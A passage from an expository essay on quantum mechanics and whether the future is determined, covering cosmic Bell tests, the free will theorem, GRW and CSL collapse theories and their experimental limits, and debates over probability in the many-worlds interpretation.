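Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, used much older light. It came from quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, and they collected it on La Palma in the Canary Islands. In the better of two runs, the light used to choose Alice's settings was 7.78 billion years old and the light used to choose Bob's was 12.21 billion years old. They measured an *S* of 2.65 in 17 minutes.

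Some settings came from stray light or detector noise instead of a quasar. Rauch and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which a hidden mechanism could use every such round to push *S* up to 4. Even then, the probability that a mechanism from the past 7.78 billion years would produce data like these was at most 7.4 in a thousand billion billion. They calculate that this rules out such a mechanism in 96 per cent of the region of space and time that could have affected the experiment.

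| Test | What chose the settings | *S* | Latest time for a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, two runs | Stars | 2.43 and 2.50 | About 600 years ago |
| La Palma, first run | Quasars | 2.65 | 7.78 billion years ago |
| La Palma, second run | Quasars | 2.63 | 3.22 billion years ago |
| BIG Bell Test | About 100,000 people | Varied | No limit, unless human choices are free |

For the BIG Bell Test, described in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018) recruited about 100,000 people to play an online game in which they typed zeros and ones as unpredictably as they could. Their 97,347,490 choices set the equipment in 13 experiments at 12 laboratories, most of them on 30 November 2016. The choices weren't very random, because the players typed zero 52 per cent of the time and switched between zero and one too often. This doesn't matter for a Bell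 test so long as the choices are uncorrelated with the particles.

Human choices are slow, however. Light travels the length of the Earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds, so a signal from a player's choice could easily have reached the distant detector in time. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) also notes that most of the 13 experiments relied on additional assumptions. Abellán and colleagues conclude that if human will is free and nothing travels faster than light, then some physical events are intrinsically random.

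None of these tests can rule out superdeterminism. The quasars, the entangled photons and the players' brains share a past that goes back to the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and a correlation in the universe's starting state would affect all of them. Hossenfelder and Palmer add that a result above 2 shows that at least one of Bell's assumptions is false, but not which one. They suggest that if a quasar photon had been a different colour, the laws of physics might have required other changes too, perhaps including the experimenter deciding not to use the quasar.

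That reply protects superdeterminism from any test of this kind, so the tests are evidence only against common causes that acted recently. A supporter acknowledges in Physics Today's *superdeterministic loophole* that physicists are still looking for a realistic test of the idea, and expects that it probably won't be a Bell experiment.

### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen proved a similar conditional, the *free will theorem*, in 2006 and strengthened it in 2009. It concerns a kind of particle for which a certain spin measurement (of the square of the spin) gives either 0 or 1 in any direction. The theorem has four premises:

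- *Spin*: if someone measures such a particle along three perpendicular directions, the results are always two 1s and one 0.
- *Twins*: physicists can prepare two such particles so that Alice and Bob, far apart, get the same result whenever they measure the same direction.
- *No influence*: if no light signal could pass between the two measurements, neither person's choice affects the other's result.
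- *Freedom*: Alice can choose any of 40 sets of three directions and Bob any of 33 single directions, and nothing in the past determines what they choose.

The conclusion is that nothing in the past determines the particles' results either.

To prove it, suppose that the past determined Bob's result for each direction he might choose. By the no-influence premise, that result is the same whichever three directions Alice chooses. By the twins premise, her result in that direction must match his. So each of the 33 directions has a single fixed value, 0 or 1, and by the spin premise any three perpendicular directions must have two 1s and one 0. But the sets of three share so many directions that no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies them all. This step is a version of the Kochen–Specker theorem.

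The first two premises are predictions of quantum theory. A defender of pilot-wave theory rejects the third, because in that theory Alice's choice can affect Bob's distant particle. Abellán and colleagues quote a version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that explicitly rules out a "preferred" frame of reference. Pilot-wave theory needs such a frame to define a universal present.

A superdeterminist rejects the fourth assumption. So does any determinist who takes it literally, because it implies that the past doesn't determine the experimenters' choices. The theorem extends this indeterminism from people to particles, so it can't be used to show that determinism is false. Calling a particle "free" means only that the past doesn't fix the result, not that the particle decides anything.

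The proof only needs the settings to be independent of whatever fixes the particles' results. This premise is weaker than freedom, and it can hold in a deterministic world. With it, the theorem rules out theories that are local, deterministic and not superdeterministic. Conway and Kochen also claimed that the theorem ruled out certain theories with real chance. Sheldon Goldstein and three colleagues replied in 2010 that this claim was wrong, and pointed out that Bell's theorem had already ruled out those deterministic theories.

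## Collapse theories and real chance

Pilot-wave theory and superdeterminism use hidden variables to keep determinism, whereas collapse theories have no hidden variables and are not deterministic. If a collapse theory is true, two silver atoms in exactly the same state can fly through the same magnet and go different ways, and no difference between them or their surroundings explains why.

### The trouble with "measurement"

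Textbook quantum mechanics already includes chance of this sort, in the collapse that occurs on measurement. But nobody has defined "measurement" precisely enough to determine when the collapse happens. Presumably one air molecule bouncing off Ana's atom doesn't count and a detector with a dial does, but the theory has no rule that separates them.

Bell called this boundary "shifty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse Theories* describes how defenders of the textbook view moved it when they needed to. Bohr answered some of Einstein's objections by treating parts of the measuring apparatus as quantum objects too, and Eugene Wigner moved the boundary all the way to the observer's consciousness.

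Angelo Bassi and GianCarlo Ghirardi proved in 2000 that if linear laws govern everything, a reasonably reliable detector will nearly always end up in a superposition of visibly different results, even if it sometimes makes mistakes or destroys the atom. A more realistic description of the apparatus therefore doesn't remove the superposition.

In *Collapse Theories*, Lewis says the objection arises from the appeal to measurement, not from collapse itself. The objection would disappear if quantum states collapsed by themselves, under a law that did not mention measurement.

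### Why such a law needs chance

Gisin found a serious obstacle to changing the Schrödinger equation so that superpositions collapse deterministically. Carlesso and Donadi (2025) explain it in *Spontaneous Collapse Models* with an example in which Alice and Bob share entangled pairs.

Suppose a new deterministic law leaves "up" and "down" atoms alone but gradually turns "left" and "right" atoms into "up" ones. If Alice measures her atoms with an upright magnet, Bob's distant atoms are half "up" and half "down", and stay that way. If she uses a sideways magnet, his are half "left" and half "right", and all become "up". Bob can find out which magnet she chose by sending his atoms through an upright magnet, so Alice can signal to him faster than light. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the two batches give Bob identical statistics because a linear law affects both in the same way.

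Gisin's argument extends this to deterministic non-linear changes to the equation in general, although the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the argument is somewhat controversial. Chance alone isn't enough either, because adding a random term to the Schrödinger equation while keeping it linear doesn't change the size of any alternative, so none of them disappears. Collapse therefore needs a law that is both non-linear and random. Pilot-wave theory avoids the problem because it doesn't change the equation.

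### One collapse in 300 million years

Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber (1986), in *Unified dynamics for microscopic and macroscopic systems*, proposed the first consistent law of this kind, and physicists call it GRW after them. Every particle in the universe occasionally undergoes a sudden collapse in position, or "hit". Three rules govern the hits:

- *When*: each particle has a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ of a hit in any given second. On average it waits 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.
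- *Where*: chance picks the centre of the hit, and it usually picks a place where the wavefunction is large, as the Born rule would suggest.
- *How*: the hit multiplies the wavefunction by a bell-shaped curve about 10⁻⁷ metres wide, and then rescales it so that the probabilities still add up to one.

Between hits, the Schrödinger equation holds as usual. At a distance *x* from the centre, the curve has the value e^(−*x*²/2*d*²), where *d* is 10⁻⁷ metres:

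| Distance from the centre | Factor that multiplies the wavefunction |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (about the size of an atom) | 0.9999995 |
| 10⁻⁷ m | 0.61 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ m | 0.000004 |
| 10⁻⁶ m (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 2 × 10⁻²² |

A hit hardly disturbs the inside of an atom, but it almost entirely removes one half of a superposition whose halves are a thousandth of a millimetre apart.

A pointer collapses much sooner than an atom because its particles are entangled. Suppose a pointer is in a superposition of two positions, so that its state is

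(every particle on the left) + (every particle on the right)

A hit on any one particle near the left-hand position multiplies the whole second term by almost zero, which localizes the other particles on the left too. A pointer has about 10²³ particles, each hit 10⁻¹⁶ times per second on average, so it undergoes about ten million hits per second.

| Object | Particles | Average wait for a hit |
|---|---|---|
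| Single particle | 1 | 300 million years |
| Silver atom | About 150 | 2 million years |
| Large virus | About 10¹⁰ | 12 days |
| Fine grain of sand | About 10¹⁸ | A hundredth of a second |
| Pointer | About 10²³ | A ten-millionth of a second |

The entanglement is essential. If 10²³ atoms were each in a separate superposition, a hit on one would not affect the others.

Ghirardi and colleagues chose the rate so that atoms would obey ordinary quantum mechanics almost indefinitely, while superpositions of pointers would vanish in a tiny fraction of a second. They made the width much larger than an atom, so that hits would not disrupt solids, but small enough to give everyday objects definite places. They did not explain where the hits come from. The theory therefore looks somewhat tailor-made, but it is precise, unlike the textbook rule.

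### Ana's atom again

Ana's atom takes about a millisecond to fly a metre from the magnet to the detector. The chance that any of its particles undergoes a hit on the way is less than one in 10¹⁶, so the atom is almost certainly still in a superposition of up and down when it arrives. An experimenter could in principle restore the original state by bringing the two beams back together, as in ordinary quantum mechanics.

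Then the detector's pointer begins to move, but only in one half of the superposition. Once its two possible positions are a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the next hit comes within about a ten-millionth of a second. If that hit is centred on the "up" position, the half in which Ana stays at home shrinks to almost nothing. The odds match the Born rule. This account refers only to the number of particles and how far apart their possible positions are, not to measurement.

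The outcome can come later if there is no pointer. If Ana looked directly for a flash of a few photons, fewer than 100,000 molecules would react in her eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that this is too few to cause a collapse, which would happen only as the signal travelled through her nerves and brain.

In a GRW world the quantum state is the complete state, and at breakfast it allowed Ana to leave and allowed her to stay. Laplace's demon, knowing everything, could have offered her only the odds. This is objective chance, and it isn't confined to laboratories, since hits occur ten million times a second in an ordinary spoon. (A hit affects distant particles at once, which seems to conflict with relativity, but Muciño Gómez (2026), in *Topics on Foundations of Physics*, argues that relativistic collapse theories avoid the alleged conflicts.)

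### Continuous collapse and gravity

In GRW, a hit singles out one electron, but quantum theory treats all electrons as interchangeable. In 1990 Ghirardi, Rimini and Philip Pearle fixed this technical flaw with *continuous spontaneous localisation*, or CSL. It replaces the hits with a faint random noise that acts everywhere, all the time, and gradually drives a superposition towards one of its parts.

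Collapse in continuous spontaneous localization (CSL) resembles a long series of fair bets. Two gamblers start with £36 and £64 and play until one of them has everything. Fair bets don't change the average amount each player holds, so the first gambler, who ends with either £100 or nothing, has a 36% chance of winning. In CSL, the squared sizes of the two parts of a superposition fluctuate in the same way, so each part's chance of being the outcome equals its initial squared size, as the Born rule requires.

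Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose separately suggested that gravity causes collapse. An object in a superposition of two places would bend space and time in two different ways at once, which Penrose thought incompatible with the principles of general relativity. In both proposals a superposition lasts for a time of roughly

ħ / *E*

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *E* is an energy that measures how much the two gravitational fields differ. Carlesso and Donadi put the time at about a million years for a proton and about a hundred-millionth of a second for a dust grain with a radius of a hundredth of a millimetre. Diósi added a full random law of motion, while Penrose offered only the lifetime.

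The Diósi–Penrose model also needs a length, *R*₀, over which each particle's mass is spread. If particles were exact points, *E* would be infinite and everything would collapse instantly. A smaller *R*₀ means faster collapse.

### Searching for the noise

Collapse theories make predictions that differ from those of quantum mechanics, so they are rival theories and not just interpretations. The direct test is to put larger and larger objects into superpositions and see whether interference disappears. Interference experiments with large molecules have found no collapse, but they could not have detected a collapse rate below about 10⁻⁷ per second, which is a billion times the GRW rate.

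Indirect tests have set much tighter limits on collapse theories than direct ones. In these theories, the noise that causes collapse also jostles particles that are already in one place, which should warm all matter very slightly. Carlesso and Donadi cite limits from cold underground detectors and even from Neptune, which cannot be gaining more heat from collapse than it radiates into space. Jostled charged particles should also emit X-rays and gamma rays.

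*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021) reports a search for this radiation under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock stops nearly all cosmic rays. The experimenters surrounded a germanium crystal, 8 centimetres across, with copper and lead. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) revisit the result in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* In about 62 days the detector recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with 506 expected from ordinary radioactivity. Curceanu and colleagues do not consider this difference compelling evidence of a signal.

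The most natural version of the model has no adjustable number. It takes *R*₀ to be the distance over which a germanium nucleus is spread out in the crystal, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. By the experimenters' formula, that value would have produced about 140,000 extra events. To fit the data, *R*₀ had to be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times as large. The Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, raised the minimum to about 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres in 2022.

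The strongest limits come from XENONnT, a tank of liquid xenon, also under Gran Sasso, that physicists built to look for dark matter. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched its data from July to November 2021 for X-rays from collapse and found no significant excess. They raised the minimum *R*₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. For CSL they improved the previous best limit by a factor of about 135, which was enough to reach the original GRW numbers:

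| Test | What it looks for | Highest CSL rate allowed, per second, at a width of 10⁻⁷ m |
|---|---|---|
| Large molecules | Loss of interference | 10⁻⁷ |
| Neptune | Extra heat | 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Cold underground detectors | Extra heat | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| XENONnT | X-rays | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The GRW collapse rate of 10⁻¹⁶ per second is nearly three times the XENONnT limit, and Aprile and colleagues found that it differs from their best fit by 9.1 standard deviations. However, they calculated the expected X-rays using the continuous spontaneous localization (CSL) model, which makes different predictions from the original 1986 GRW model for systems of many particles.

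Several collapse models are still possible. CSL could have a lower rate or a greater width, as long as collapse is fast enough to prevent superpositions that people could see. For the Diósi–Penrose model, estimates for objects a hundredth of a millimetre across suggest that *R*₀ can be up to about 10⁻⁷ metres, some 200 times the XENONnT minimum, before collapse becomes too slow. All these limits assume "white" noise, which is equally strong at every frequency. "Coloured" noise that fades at high frequencies would produce fewer X-rays, so the X-ray limits would constrain it less. Curceanu and colleagues warn that supporters of coloured noise must specify it exactly and test it against experiments at lower frequencies.

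Penrose's own proposal remains untested. It gives a lifetime for a superposition but no law of motion for the collapse, so it predicts no radiation that experiments could look for. Physicists have suggested putting a tiny mirror into a superposition and timing its collapse, but isolating the mirror well enough is still very hard.

### What a signal would show

If a future detector found X-rays with exactly the predicted spectrum, physicists would have good evidence of a universal noise that the standard equations leave out, but not yet proof of collapse. Carlesso and Donadi point out that a random field acting on matter through an ordinary, linear Schrödinger equation gives the same average results as the collapse equation without collapsing anything. A supporter of many worlds could accept such a field.

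A signal also wouldn't prove that the noise is truly random. The starting state of the universe could have fixed the value of the noise at every place and time. Given those values, the CSL equation has only one solution, so the world would be deterministic. The values would be hidden variables, and by Bell's theorem this deterministic theory would still have to give up locality or another of Bell's assumptions. Chance would also explain everything the theory does, and more simply. A signal would therefore make determinism less plausible without refuting it.

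Finding no signal is equally inconclusive. It counts against particular collapse theories, but the future would be just as undetermined if collapse were slower than those theories predict.

### Is the future also unsettled?

If collapse is random, the future is undetermined, but it could still be settled, like the throw of Sudbery's die. Mariani and Torrengo accept this point in *The Indeterminate Present and the Open Future*, crediting it to Pooley, and look for something other than randomness that could make the future unsettled.

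On the usual view of an unsettled future, everything about the present is definite and only claims about the future lack a truth value. Mariani and Torrengo find this view unstable because, if noon is fully definite and six o'clock will be fully definite when it arrives, one could easily conclude that at noon we merely lack knowledge of what will happen. They propose that the present itself contains something indefinite, which later becomes definite in one of several ways. Their everyday example is a senator who at noon has not decided how to vote at six.

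They find real openness in superpositions. While Ana's atom is in flight, its vertical spin is neither definitely up nor definitely down, and a collapse later makes it one or the other. Collapse also has a built-in direction in time, and GRW's laws, unlike the Schrödinger equation, do not work equally well in reverse. That would explain why the future is open in a way the past is not.

The philosopher Craig Callender has raised two objections to this sort of argument. The first is that an atom with a definite sideways spin has an indefinite vertical spin and vice versa, so a collapse that makes one property definite makes another indefinite. Mariani and Torrengo reply that in GRW collapse always concerns position, so only superpositions of position matter. Callender's second objection is that GRW never produces an exactly definite position, because the bell-shaped curve never reaches zero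 and so shrinks the losing half without eliminating it. Mariani and Torrengo reply that every collapse theory has to solve this "tails problem", perhaps by counting an object as being in a place when nearly all of its quantum state is there. Their argument depends on some solution of this kind.

Collapse theories have the odd consequence that, in a universe with only a few particles that never interact, collapses would hardly ever happen and the future would not be open.

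The proposal gives an unsettled future a plausible physical basis, but it doesn't show that the future is unsettled. Someone who believes in a single real history can say, without contradicting GRW, that the atom's vertical spin is indefinite at noon and will be up at six. The proposal also works best for the moments when the atom is in flight. It is much less clear which indefinite fact at breakfast, when the silver was still in the furnace, would have made "Ana will leave" unsettled. According to a footnote, one of the two philosophers is very sympathetic to the view that the future isn't open.

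### Morita's argument against openness

Morita (2022), in *Why the future cannot be open in the quantum world*, argues that the future cannot be open if quantum mechanics is complete, meaning that it needs no hidden variables. Morita calls the future open if the value an observer will find is not yet fixed.

If the wavefunction describes the physical state completely, Ana's atom has no definite vertical spin until the measurement gives it one, and the Schrödinger equation cannot describe this change. But Morita argues that measurement is a physical process like any other, and that every physical process must obey the Schrödinger equation. So either something non-physical, such as the observer's mind, causes the change, or the equation does cover the atom, the detector and the observer together. Morita rejects a non-physical cause, and if the equation covers everything, the future is determined.

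In the other case, the wavefunction is incomplete, and the quantity an observer is going to measure already has a definite value. By the Kochen–Specker theorem, not every quantity can have one. If the observer could change her mind about what to measure, a distant entangled particle would have to acquire a new property instantly. Morita avoids this by concluding that the observer's final choice, like the result, must have been fixed in advance.

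The first case fails against collapse theories. Morita is right that nothing justifies a special law for measurements, but GRW has no such law. Its hits happen to all particles at all times, in spoons as well as in detectors. In GRW, collapse is a physical process that doesn't obey the Schrödinger equation, and Morita's premise excludes it without an argument. GRW is a different theory from quantum mechanics, but if the case sets it aside for that reason, it shows little more than that the future is determined if a deterministic equation governs everything and each measurement has a single result.

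The second case assumes that nothing can affect a distant particle instantly. Bell's theorem already makes that premise hard to defend, and anyone who keeps it by assuming that the observer's choice was fixed in advance comes close to superdeterminism. Morita's argument therefore gives no independent reason to think that the atom's path was fixed before it reached the detector.

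## Many worlds, where every outcome happens

In 1957, the American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed that the Schrödinger equation governs everything and that a measurement does not have a single result. He dropped the collapse rule and added no hidden variables, which leaves only the quantum state and its deterministic equation. The state of the world at breakfast then fixes its state at every later time, but that one future contains both Ana leaving and Ana staying. Most people know this idea as the *many-worlds interpretation*.

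### From one atom to two Anas

When Ana's atom leaves the upright magnet, it is in an equal superposition of up and down. There is one Ana, waiting at home, and nothing about her depends on the atom yet. The two parts of the state can still interfere. Suppose the laboratory brings the two beams back together and sends the atom through another sideways magnet. The up and down parts each contribute 0.5 to the result "left". The probability is the square of their sum, which is 1, so the atom is certain to go left. For "right", the contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. If the atom had simply gone either up or down, we would square each contribution before adding, and left and right would each have a probability of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

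Suppose the atom reaches the detector instead. The detector's pointer moves in only one half of the superposition, so the detector is now entangled with the atom. Air molecules and light bounce off the pointer, and each ends up in a slightly different state depending on where the pointer is. This process, called decoherence, shrinks any interference between the halves in proportion to the overlap between the two states of the surroundings. If the two states of a single molecule overlap by 99 per cent, a thousand molecules reduce the interference to less than one part in 20,000, and far more than that hit a pointer in air in a millionth of a second. After that, squaring the amplitudes before adding them gives the right probabilities for all practical purposes.

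Then the laboratory rings Ana, and she joins the superposition too, hearing "up" in one half and "down" in the other. Wallace (2026) points out in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that no one in either half hears a blur of the two, so the theory agrees with what people experience.

Wallace calls each half a "world" in the same sense that Earth and Mars are worlds, because its parts interact strongly with each other and hardly at all with anything else. A world is also called a *branch*. Branching happens outside laboratories too. For example, a cosmic ray both hits and misses a strand of DNA, and soon a cell both has and hasn't mutated. Since a branch is a pattern in the quantum state rather than something added to it, there is no exact instant when one branch becomes two.

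### The case for it

Wallace defends many worlds as the only consistent reading of the physics that people already use. He considers three things a quantum state might be. It might record our ignorance of properties that an atom already has, but interference rules out the simple version of this view. It might only be advice about what a measurement will show, but then physicists need another theory to explain what their measuring devices do, and devices such as lasers work on quantum principles themselves. Or it might describe what is really there. This third view can explain why nobody sees a detector pointing two ways at once if observers branch too, each seeing one result.

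Wallace thinks that, in practice, physicists treat the quantum state as a description of the system before decoherence and as a summary of their ignorance afterwards. This gives the right predictions, but the two attitudes contradict each other. He also thinks that neither pilot-wave theory nor collapse theories have an adequate field-theory version, so he regards both as proofs of concept.

This is a good argument that many worlds needs less new physics than its rivals. But it supports the existence of the other branches only if the Schrödinger equation holds for detectors and people, and nobody has tested the equation on anything nearly that large. Wallace accepts that an experiment could show that it fails at that scale. He also mentions views on which facts hold only relative to an observer. These might avoid the other branches, but they give up an observer-independent picture of the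 world.

He is much less patient with philosophers who reject many worlds because it conflicts with their ideas about persons or probability. When relativity conflicted with ideas about the passage of time, he argues, people did not normally conclude that relativity was false. The comparison works better for persons than for probability. Physicists tested quantum theory by checking the probabilities it predicts, so an interpretation that couldn't make sense of those probabilities would take away the evidence for the theory.

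### Is Ana's future open?

The future of all the worlds together is determined, but it is harder to say whether Ana's own future is open. If two later people have an equal claim to be her, it isn't clear what "Ana's future" refers to.

Sudbery holds that "the result Ana will hear" doesn't refer to anything definite yet. Seen from outside, the total state is a fact and all its parts occur, but from inside, Ana experiences one part, and the others are things that might have happened but didn't. John Bell had pointed out that nothing in the theory links a part of the state at one time to any particular part later. So at breakfast there is no fact about which result she will hear. Sudbery proposes that "Ana will leave" is then half true, and that the probability of a future event is a degree of truth.

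Such degrees don't behave like ordinary truth values. "Ana will leave" and "Ana will stay" are each half true, and joining them with "or" gives a completely true sentence, but joining "Ana will leave" to itself with "or" gives one that is still half true. Sudbery also sees that Bell's point threatens the idea of a definite past, because Ana's only link to a particular yesterday is her memory, which is part of today's state. He claims that no other scientific theory makes the future truly open, meaning unsettled. Mariani and Torrengo would disagree, since they argued that collapse theories can do this.

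Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, thinks there is already something Ana doesn't know. On his view, a person can be a whole history through time, and the quantum state contains many histories that are exactly alike until the atom reaches the detector. The Ana who asks "Will I leave?" at breakfast belongs to one of these histories, but she cannot tell which. Wallace has defended a similar view. He now writes that almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are probably about where we are in a branching reality.

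Butterfield (2012), in *On Time chez Dummett*, connects this kind of uncertainty to the philosopher Michael Dummett's suggestion that a complete description of a world in time must include words such as "now". A reader cannot work out today's date from a full list of dated events, and perhaps Ana likewise cannot work out which branch is hers from a full list of branches.

The physicist Adrian Kent objects that today's date is a fact and Ana's branch at breakfast is not. Kent (2013), in *One world versus many*, points out that the state before the experiment contains Ana, but nothing in the mathematics corresponds to "Ana, who will leave". Saunders replies that one can write the state just before the measurement as

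(atom up, Ana waiting) + (atom down, Ana waiting)

leaving out the numbers, so that there is an Ana in each half. But one can also write the same state as (atom left, Ana waiting), with a single Ana, so the two Anas seem to come from the notation. Kent's advice to anyone who wants two of them at breakfast is to add them to the theory as an extra postulate. That would be a high price, because the main attraction of many worlds is that it adds nothing.

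As a fallback, Saunders also argues that even if Ana knows both results will occur, she has to act as if she were uncertain. If she prepares for only one result, the Ana who sees the other will be unprepared, so she has to hedge, as people do when they buy insurance.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that Ana has nothing to be uncertain about. Greaves follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that having a future means there are later people with the right connections to you, such as causal links and similarities. Two later Anas have these connections to the Ana at breakfast, so she will leave and she will stay, although nobody will do both. "Which one will I do?" is a bad question, like asking exactly where an electron is when it has no exact location. She should care about both successors, and her choices still matter because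 they affect what each of them will have.

Greaves and Saunders agree that there is a short period of real ignorance. After the detector has registered the atom and before the telephone rings, there are two Anas, and neither knows which one she is. At breakfast their answers differ:

| View | "Ana will leave", said at breakfast | What Ana doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sudbery | Half true | Nothing yet, since there is no fact to know |
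| Saunders | True or false, depending on whose history it is | Which history is hers |
| Greaves | True, and so is "Ana will stay" | Nothing |

Greaves adds in a footnote that Ana will see each result only to some degree, so this view is closer to Sudbery's than it appears in the table.

The disagreement is partly about whether worlds split or run side by side. If one world splits, one Ana becomes two, and there is no earlier fact about which of them she will be. If worlds are complete histories that run from the beginning of the universe to its end, each Ana has just one future, which was settled all along, although she could not have known what it was. Wallace suspects that these may be two descriptions of the same reality, with no fact about which is correct. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether Ana's future is settled.

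### The problem of probability

Each branch has a *weight*, which is the squared size of its part of the state. Defenders of many worlds want to identify weight with probability. On this view, a neutron has a 50 per cent chance of decaying in the next 608 seconds because the branches in which it decays will have half the total weight. But Everett titled a long manuscript on his theory "Wave Mechanics Without Probability", and it isn't obvious that he left any room for probability.

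Greaves divides the problem of probability in two. If every result is certain to occur, it may make no sense to call one of them probable. If it does make sense, somebody still has to explain why the probabilities should follow the Born rule.

Suppose the numbers in the state of Ana's atom were 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down. The Born rule gives odds of 36 to 64, though equal odds might seem more natural because there seems to be one branch for each result. If all branches were equally probable, quantum theory would contradict experiments. A thousand such atoms have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and in nearly all of them about 500 atoms go up, but physicists see about 360.

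Saunders gives several reasons not to count branches. Suppose that, in the branch where Ana leaves, the laboratory measures a second atom to choose her airline. There are now three branches, and she leaves in two. Counting would raise her chance of leaving from one half to two thirds because of a measurement made after the decision. Dividing the probability equally at every split would avoid this, but it would allow signals faster than light.

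A deeper reason is that branches have no definite number. Air currents and scattered light cause branching all the time, and the total depends on how finely one describes them. Wallace says a description that gives 100 branches at one scale may give 10,000 at a smaller scale. A tiny change in the quantum state can also add an enormous number of branches with almost no weight, so the count would jump while the weights hardly changed.

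This rules out the obvious alternative to weight, but it doesn't show that weight is probability. Everett had a theorem that seems to help. For a thousand atoms, the sequences in which between 315 and 405 atoms go up have more than 99 per cent of the total weight. But the other sequences also occur, and dismissing them as improbable because their weight is small would assume that weight is probability.

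Saunders replies that every theory of chance has unlucky observers. Someone struck by lightning several times may find it hard to believe that nobody is out to get him, and in a large enough universe with real chance, some laboratory will get a thousand misleading results in a row. This is a fair reply about the existence of unlucky observers, but it doesn't explain why Ana should expect not to be one of them. A theory with real chance at least implies that she probably won't be.

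### A bet on two branches

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a solution based on how a rational person would bet. Wallace later strengthened the argument, which begins with two branches of equal weight.

Suppose somebody offers Ana £100 if a screen in the laboratory shows "up", and that she cares only about what the screen shows. In the plain game, the screen reports what the atom did. In the swapped game, the laboratory measures the atom in the same way, but a switch then reverses the screen. The argument has three steps:

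- The switch turns every "up" into a "down". So Ana should be as confident of "up" in the plain game as she is of "down" in the swapped game.
- The plain game ends in the state 0.707 (screen "up") + 0.707 (screen "down"). The swapped game ends in 0.707 (screen "down") + 0.707 (screen "up"), which is the same state. So she should be as confident of "up" in one game as in the other.
- It follows that, in the swapped game, she should be equally confident of "up" and "down". The same holds for the plain game, so the odds are even.

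When the branches have sizes of 0.6 and 0.8, the two games end in different states, so the second step rightly fails. Deutsch handles unequal weights by adding a device that divides the up branch into nine branches and the down branch into sixteen, each with a size of 0.2 and a weight of 0.04. By the argument for equal weights, Ana should give each of these twenty-five branches one twenty-fifth. The nine up branches then total nine twenty-fifths, or 36 per cent, as the Born rule requires.

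Ana can be "confident" in this sense without being unsure of anything. If Greaves is right, the argument establishes how much she should care about each successor when she chooses between bets. Greaves thinks this would also preserve the evidence for quantum theory, because someone who bets by weight can treat experimental results as support for a theory just as someone who bets by chance can.

The argument assumes that Ana shouldn't care how the laboratory carries out the measurement, or about extra branching that changes nothing she values. Saunders defends the second assumption by arguing that nobody can sensibly care about branching for its own sake, because it happens everywhere and nobody can control it. Greaves finds the first assumption hard to justify if Ana is looking after several successors instead of wondering about one result. Greaves concludes that an Everettian should simply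 accept the Born rule as a basic principle of rational action. On this view, the betting argument shows that the principle is coherent but wouldn't persuade someone who rejected it.

### Kent's objections

Kent argues that there is more than one rational way to care about one's successors. One of his characters, the "future self elitist", wants the best possible version of himself to exist somewhere and has little interest in the rest. He would pay £99 for a bet that pays £100 in a branch with half the total weight, which leaves one successor £1 richer and the other £99 poorer. This would be foolish in a single world, where the best result might never happen, but in many worlds it is certain to happen. Another character cares most about his worst-off successor. Kent compares these characters to parents dividing an estate among their children, who can rationally choose more than one formula.

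The elitist is also indifferent between betting on "up" and betting on "down", so the swap argument doesn't rule him out. Further axioms of decision theory do, including one that requires a person's later choices to agree with their earlier plans. Kent thinks such axioms express one reasonable preference among many.

He also doubts that weights have to matter. He imagines a multiverse in which pressing a red button deletes a universe and creates several successors, each with a different number printed on a tape. The beings who run the multiverse also write a "weight" somewhere inconspicuous in each successor. These weights could obey the same arithmetic as quantum weights, yet the inhabitants would have no reason to care about them. Unlike these weights, quantum weights affect how parts of a state interfere, but they lose this role once the branches have decohered.

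Another difficulty is that Wallace's branches have no exact boundaries, so their weights aren't quite exact either. His axioms nevertheless require a rational person to rank every pair of available actions. Kent compares this to "trying to build a skyscraper on mud". Ignoring very small weights isn't always safe, because a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a loss of 10³⁰ units counts as much in the average as a certain loss of 100,000 units. People who maximise average value in a single world have the same problem with tiny chances of catastrophe.

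Other critics, whom Kent cites, suspect that the argument is circular. Physicists use decoherence to identify branches, and they usually neglect small amounts of interference because the Born rule makes them improbable. Saunders answers that one can describe where the quantum state is sharply peaked without calling the peaks probable. One can also include the measuring device in the calculation and check whether the small terms affect its pointer. This shows that the description doesn't need the word "probability", but it is less clear that it gives an independent reason to ignore the small terms.

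Kent thinks single-world theories have an easier way to deal with randomness, one that doesn't require objective chance. He proposes a deterministic theory that takes a long record of results, written as ones and zeros, as given and adds the claim that nobody can compress it much. If 99 per cent of the digits were ones, the record could be compressed to about a twelfth of its length, and the claim would be false. Many worlds has no counterpart to this test, because every possible record occurs in some branch. The proposal also separates randomness from indeterminism, since the record could be a fixed feature of the world, like a constant of nature.

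Kent's objections show that the betting argument depends much more on its axioms than on the physics. Saunders can fairly reply that rival theories have nothing better, since most accounts of chance simply assume that a 36 per cent chance should count for 36 per cent in a bet.

### What five derivations assume

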